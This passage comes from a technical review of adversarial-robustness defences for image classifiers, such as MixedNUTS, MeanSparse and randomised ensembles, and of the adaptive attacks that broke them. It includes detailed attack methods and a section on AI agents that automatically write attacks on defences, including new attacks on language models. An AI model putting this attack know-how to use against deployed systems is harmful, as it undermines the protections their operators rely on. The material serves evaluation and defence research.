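| CIFAR-10 | 0.985 | 70.0% | 69.71% | 0.3 points |
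| CIFAR-100 | 0.985 | 42.0% | 41.80% | 0.2 points |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 59.0% | 58.50% | 0.5 points |

A true lower bound cannot exceed the measured accuracy, so the estimates must be too high. Chance is one possible reason, since only about six to eleven of the tuning images per dataset could fall below the threshold. The resulting standard error is about 0.3 points of robust accuracy on each dataset, which is enough to explain the CIFAR shortfalls but only about half of the ImageNet shortfall.

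All three differences have the same sign, which suggests a systematic error as well. The search overestimated the margins because its perturbations did not target the transformed network. Bai and colleagues' second attack on CIFAR-100 did target it and found smaller margins, but they did not report how many were below the published threshold. That number would give a better estimate of the lower bound.

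Even the second attack may have overestimated the margins, because it targeted a network with the flat stretches described above and Bai and colleagues don't mention using the bypass there. An attack could avoid those stretches by directly lowering the robust network's top normalised logit. On CIFAR-100, the share of images where the top logit stays above about 3.4 and the answer stays correct would come close to the lower bound.

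### Attacks aimed at both networks

The substitute mixture blends the two networks in fixed proportions, which may not be the best way to attack both at once. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the gradient's size doesn't matter when the attack targets a single network. But in a blend, the network with the larger gradient determines most of the signs.

The gradient of a softmax probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). If the standard network gives the true class 0.9999 and the robust network gives it 0.6, the factors are 0.0001 and 0.24, a ratio of 2,400. The standard network's logits change about 16 times faster in the CIFAR-10 measurements of Yang and colleagues, but this offsets only a small part of the difference. The cross-entropy attack would therefore start by targeting the robust network almost entirely, and might use up its budget on changes that don't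 help to fool the standard one.

For each wrong class j, a joint attack could track two goals separately: raising the standard network's logit for j above all the others, and lowering the robust network's lead over j. It would give more weight to whichever goal it had not yet reached. Using logits instead of probabilities would avoid the saturation. The attack could also try more classes than AutoAttack's targeted attacks, which try at most nine wrong classes per image, although CIFAR-100 has 99 and ImageNet has 999. Trying more classes matters most when two classes have high robust logits, because the attack then succeeds only if the standard network predicts one particular wrong class.

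No published test of MixedNUTS appears to use an attack of this kind. Such an attack could lower the measured accuracy only on images between the two bounds, so its effect would probably be small if the margins are about as large as Bai and colleagues estimate.

### Other budgets and norms

The published MixedNUTS accuracies cover only unmodified images and the usual l-infinity budgets. The mixture is more accurate than its robust network on unmodified images but slightly less accurate at the full budget, so its advantage disappears somewhere in between. Even a weak attacker may be able to eliminate it, because small perturbations can fool the standard network and undo its corrections to the robust network's predictions.

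At larger budgets, the mixture may lose accuracy faster than its robust network would alone. Bai and colleagues chose the threshold for one budget, and a stronger attacker can push more images below that threshold before the robust network changes its answer. A user who expects stronger attacks could repeat the search at the larger budget, which would probably raise the mixing weight and reduce the gain in clean accuracy.

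The margin lemma holds for any norm, but a robust network can keep large margins under attacks in one norm and lose them under attacks in another. Scionis and colleagues measured robust accuracy under different norms for 30 robust classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. One CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks had 67.8% robust accuracy at the usual l-infinity budget and 70.3% at an l2 budget of 0.5. Under the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, it had only 10.4% at a budget of 12. An ImageNet network had 45.3% at the usual l-infinity budget but only 4.8% at an l2 budget of 3. A mixture containing a robust network that fails this badly would almost certainly fail too, because the upper bound falls with the robust network's margins.

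When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. A mixture's rank at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of its rank at other budgets.

### Evaluation by outsiders

The strongest published attack on MixedNUTS comes from its designers. As of April 2026, RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 mixture at 70.08% under AutoAttack and gives 69.71%, from the original evaluation, as the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. The leaderboard does not flag the result as potentially unreliable, but the AutoAttack figure comes from the weaker of the two attacks. No independent attack on these mixtures appears to have been published by late 2026.

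Scionis and colleagues tested no mixture of a standard and a robust network. They used only gradient-based attacks, which they warn do not faithfully test defences with non-differentiable parts. The straight-through bypass would make MixedNUTS compatible with their method, and Bai and colleagues have published the code for their own adaptive attacks and the weights of the standard networks. An outside team could therefore extend the existing attack with a joint objective, more target classes or other norms without training anything.

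## How other ensembles and training-free defences fared under stronger attacks

The lack of an outside attack on MixedNUTS matters because such attacks have lowered the reported robustness of many similar defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Zhang and colleagues write that every defence supported only by tests, except adversarial training, has eventually been broken. Several of the broken defences combined networks or added a component to a finished network, as mixtures do.

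### Ensembles of weak or varied networks

In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining weak defences could produce a strong one. Two of their combinations had parts meant to work together, and the third joined three independent defences. An attacker who knew the design defeated all three combinations with small perturbations. Adding defences helps only if fooling one makes the others harder to fool, which evidently wasn't the case here.

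Some later ensembles were trained to create that conflict. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, including two ensembles. The networks in one ensemble were trained to spread probability differently across the wrong classes, so that a perturbation that fooled one network would be less likely to fool the rest. The other ensemble combined networks that computed at different numerical precision. Neither kept its reported robustness. Most of the thirteen original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but these were too weak.

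Another of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. On RobustBench, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of this type has 0.16% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, whereas ordinary networks of that size reach more than 40% after adversarial training. Adversarial training needs useful gradients to find strong perturbations. The abrupt changes in this network's activations probably made its gradients misleading during training too, so it never learned to resist such perturbations.

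### Choosing a network at random

In *Randomization Matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed a classifier that picks one of several networks at random for each image. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that outperforms it. In their tests, the method was considerably more robust than adversarial training.

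Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual adaptive form of PGD, which follows the gradient of the average loss, can badly overestimate the robustness of randomised ensembles. Suppose an ensemble has two networks, and raising a pixel value would fool one while lowering it would fool the other. The two gradients cancel, so PGD hardly changes the pixel and both networks still classify the image correctly. Changing the pixel in either direction would have fooled one network and reduced expected accuracy on that image to 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that avoids this problem, and found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks.

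A mixed classifier averages the networks' probabilities instead of picking one network at random, which changes what an attacker gains by fooling the standard network. Suppose the robust network has a mixing weight of 0.8, and an attacked image fools the standard network but not the robust one, which is right with a margin of 0.30. Picking the robust network 80% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time, while averaging gives it every time because the margin is above the threshold of 0.25. With a margin of 0.08, averaging can be wrong every time, while the random choice is still right 80% of the time.

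### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble built from a single network. The method makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them into the network together. Small classifiers attached to intermediate layers each produce a set of logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

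CrossMax limits the influence of any one layer. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from that class's values. The score for a class is its k-th highest value across the layers. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" logits of (5, 3), (4, 3) and (1, 9), and k is 2. The first subtraction gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−8, 0), and the second changes nothing. The second-highest values are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins. A plain average would give 3.3 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", so the third layer would change the answer to "dog".

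The same rule hides information from an attacker. In the example, the score for "dog" depends only on the second layer, and the score for "cat" stays at 0 under any small change, so the gradient doesn't show how to influence the other two layers.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it in stages. Their main step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average while searching for perturbations, then test those perturbations on the real defence. They also averaged gradients over many random draws to cancel the effect of the noise. The table below starts with PGD, and each later row adds to the attack in the row above.

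| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations found without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a version based on Auto-PGD reduced the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The tests used only 100 images, with ten runs each, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

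Two existing checks would have indicated a problem with the original evaluation. A plot of the loss around an image showed tall spikes, which mostly disappeared once the randomness was fixed or averaged out. The other check retrains the final layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial version nearby, then runs the original attack, which found one in only 60% of cases.

The defence had seemed credible partly because attacks on it produced perturbations that looked meaningful. For example, an unlimited attack towards "cat" produced cat-like shapes, as attacks on adversarially trained networks often do. The result shows that attacks can produce meaningful-looking perturbations even when a network has very little robustness.

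Attacks can contain errors too. Fort found that an earlier version of the re-evaluation measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total exceeded the budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program, which would also be sensible for an attack on MixedNUTS.

### MeanSparse

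The closest comparison to MixedNUTS is a method that also modifies a finished robust network without retraining it. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert an extra step before the network's activation functions. For a value a in a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, the step returns

$$\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

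Here α sets the width of the flattened range and is not the mixing weight. If μ is 0.2, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, every value between −0.05 and 0.45 becomes 0.2. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. Computing the means and standard deviations takes one pass through the training set, which is under two minutes on CIFAR-10. Flattening barely changes clean accuracy.

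AutoAttack suggested new records for robust accuracy. RobustBench then lists lower figures from adaptive attacks:

| Robust network | Unmodified | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under the adaptive attack, the apparent gains of 1.0 to 2.1 points became losses of 0.4 to 2.1 points. On CIFAR-10, this attack was Auto-PGD with a smooth function substituted for the extra step when computing gradients. The step's derivative is zero throughout the flattened range, so the ordinary attack has no gradient to follow there. The reported gain on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12%, is doubtful for the same reason.

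Amini and colleagues knew that their method masks gradients and offered two tests in its defence. One used Square Attack, which needs no gradients and left a small CIFAR-10 network with 57.37% accuracy without the method and 60.30% with it. But Square Attack was much weaker on this network than Auto-PGD, which reduced the unmodified version's accuracy to 49.12%. Flattening may also hinder a random search like Square Attack's, because many small trial changes then have less effect on the output.

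They also designed an adaptive attack, which penalises perturbations that change values inside the flattened range. It lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified network. The penalty steers the attack away from changes that the flattening step would erase, but it doesn't restore the missing gradient, so even an attack that uses full knowledge of a defence can miss its main weakness.

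RobustBench's automatic warning, which relies on Square Attack, did not flag either CIFAR-10 model. A more useful warning sign was that a simple change to a finished network seemed to make it more robust. In a similar case on the leaderboard, researchers added a block that solves a differential equation to an existing robust network. Under AutoAttack, the new network's robust accuracy was 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the original. It fell to 64.20% when perturbations made on the original network were applied to the new one.

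### Averaging over shifted images

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another training-free addition. The method shifts the image by up to d pixels in each direction, computes the network's features for every shifted copy, realigns the features and averages them. With d = 3, this takes 49 passes through the network. Averaging is meant to partly cancel a perturbation's effects, which should differ between copies, while the image's own features reinforce each other.

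Earlier evidence on such methods is discouraging. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports that ensembles over transformed images were less robust to adaptive attacks than expected. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that adjust the input or network during classification. None significantly improved on the network it started from, and some were worse.

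For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lao and colleagues report that averaging raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.37% to 55.17%. Accuracy fell to 52.39% when the attacker could use every shifted copy and its gradient, which removed about a third of the gain. Under AutoAttack, averaging raised accuracy from 44.11% to 49.78%, but they report no AutoAttack result for a fully informed attacker. The true robust accuracy is at most 49.78%, and the remaining gain may shrink further.

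Averaging raised the accuracy of an MLP-Mixer without adversarial training from 0.03% to 65.38% under PGD at 8/255, which is higher than the adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached with the same defence. The result is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. The accuracy was probably so high because the attack didn't target the averaged network.

The measured correlations also suggest a smaller benefit than perfect cancellation would give. If N copies respond to a perturbation with equal strength and an average correlation of ρ, averaging reduces the typical size of the response to

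$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

of its original value. With 49 uncorrelated copies, this is 0.14. Under a fully informed attack on an ImageNet transformer, the correlation in the final block was 0.36, which gives 0.61. An attacker who knows the shifts can look for a perturbation that works on all of them, and the correlation measures how far that succeeds.

Lao and colleagues consider the memory needed for such an attack a defence in itself. Memory use for one ImageNet-sized picture rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes, which they call impractical on standard hardware. But many research processors have several times that much memory, and an attacker can manage with less. The attacker can compute the average without storing the intermediate values, then process the shifted copies one at a time and add up their gradients. This takes longer but produces exactly the same gradient.

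### A noisy ensemble built to obscure gradients

Some recent defences are still designed to mask gradients. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train five networks with different amounts of noise and different degrees of label smoothing. The ensemble adds further noise when it classifies an image, explicitly to obscure its gradients, and combines the networks' outputs by a weighted vote or a geometric median.

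On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 0.03, the attacker's success rate was 46.00% against the weighted version and 96.56% against a single network trained with noise. The attack on the single network targeted that network directly, whereas each attack on the ensemble targeted one member, and the success rate is how often the perturbations worked across the group. No attack targeted the ensemble as a whole, and Square Attack was not used. The ensemble's result therefore measures only how well it resists perturbations transferred between members, which are much easier to resist than an attack on all members at once.

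The same paper gives randomized-smoothing certificates. On CIFAR-10, with the heaviest noise, the weighted ensemble has 20% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.0, compared with 11% for a single smoothed network. Clean accuracy at this noise level is 47%. The largest change the l-infinity budget allows, 0.03 to each of the 3,072 values, has an l2 length of 1.66. Certified accuracy is 15% at a radius of 1.5 and 10% at 1.75, so the guarantee at that budget covers only 10% to 15% of images. This is far less robustness than the transfer test suggests.

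### Attacks written by AI agents

Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do the expert work of attacking a defence. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images to attack, and succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

In the March 2025 version, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. It worked in four steps, and the number of defences that passed each step shows where it got stuck:

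| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Build a working single-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to many steps | 11 |

Many of the early failures to break a defence came from old or complicated code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow software library. Later failures came from masked gradients. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with a made-up gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a remedy. Giving it a paper describing a successful attack on the defence didn't help much.

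The agents did much better on 24 simplified defences written as exercises, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. By July 2025, Claude Opus 4 had broken 30% of the real defences and all the agents together had broken 37%, according to the published version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones would very probably do better.

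By 2026, agents were also inventing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that start with a library of known attacks, propose a new one, test it with a fixed amount of computation and build on the results. Their attacks beat all of the more than thirty existing methods tested. The targets were language models, and no similar 2026 study of image defences appears to have been published. The approach should carry over well to image classifiers, since a program can immediately check whether an attacked image fools one. The agents did significantly worse without the library, but the published attack code for MixedNUTS provides a starting point for attacking that defence.

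The benchmark's test for a broken defence is too coarse for mixtures. An error of two or three points, like the one in MeanSparse's figures, would never count. The threshold of half the clean accuracy is 41.54% for the CIFAR-100 mixture, so the mixture's measured robust accuracy of 41.80% is almost low enough to count as broken, even though the robust network alone scores about the same. An agent looking for weaknesses in a mixture would need a finer target, such as the number of additional images it can break.

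### What standard-robust mixtures have in common with these defences

MixedNUTS has some of the features that accompanied these failures, but not others:

| Feature | Defences with it | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness without adversarial training | "Ensemble everything everywhere", CEAR | No |
| Robust accuracy apparently above that of the network it modifies | MeanSparse, differential-equation block | No |
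| Randomness | Randomised ensembles, "Ensemble everything everywhere", CEAR | No |
| Steps that block or flatten gradients | CrossMax, MeanSparse | Yes |
| Reliance on one perturbation not fooling several members | Diversity ensembles, CEAR | Partly |
| Strongest attack designed by the defence's own authors | MeanSparse, before its re-evaluation | Yes |

When a defence seemed more robust than the networks it was built from, stronger attacks usually removed the extra robustness. MixedNUTS gets its robustness from an adversarially trained network, and its reported robustness is slightly lower than that network's alone. Its flattened steps are also applied outside the network, after training, so they cannot have weakened the adversarial training, as the abrupt activations probably did.

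Only the difficulty of fooling several networks at once protected the diversity ensembles. A mixture relies on that difficulty only for images where the robust network's margin is below the threshold, because the margin lemma covers the rest.

Two of the networks modified in MeanSparse are also the robust classifiers in the CIFAR mixtures, so its results give a rough idea of how much an unnoticed evaluation error could matter. AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of these modified networks by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. If the MixedNUTS figures were wrong by the same amounts, the CIFAR-10 mixture would lose 4.5 points of robust accuracy and gain 1.9 points on clean images, which is a poor trade-off unless attacks are rare. The CIFAR-100 mixture would lose 3.4 points and gain 7.9. The real error is probably smaller, because Bai and colleagues' attack already bypasses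 the flattened steps, whereas the AutoAttack runs on MeanSparse did not.
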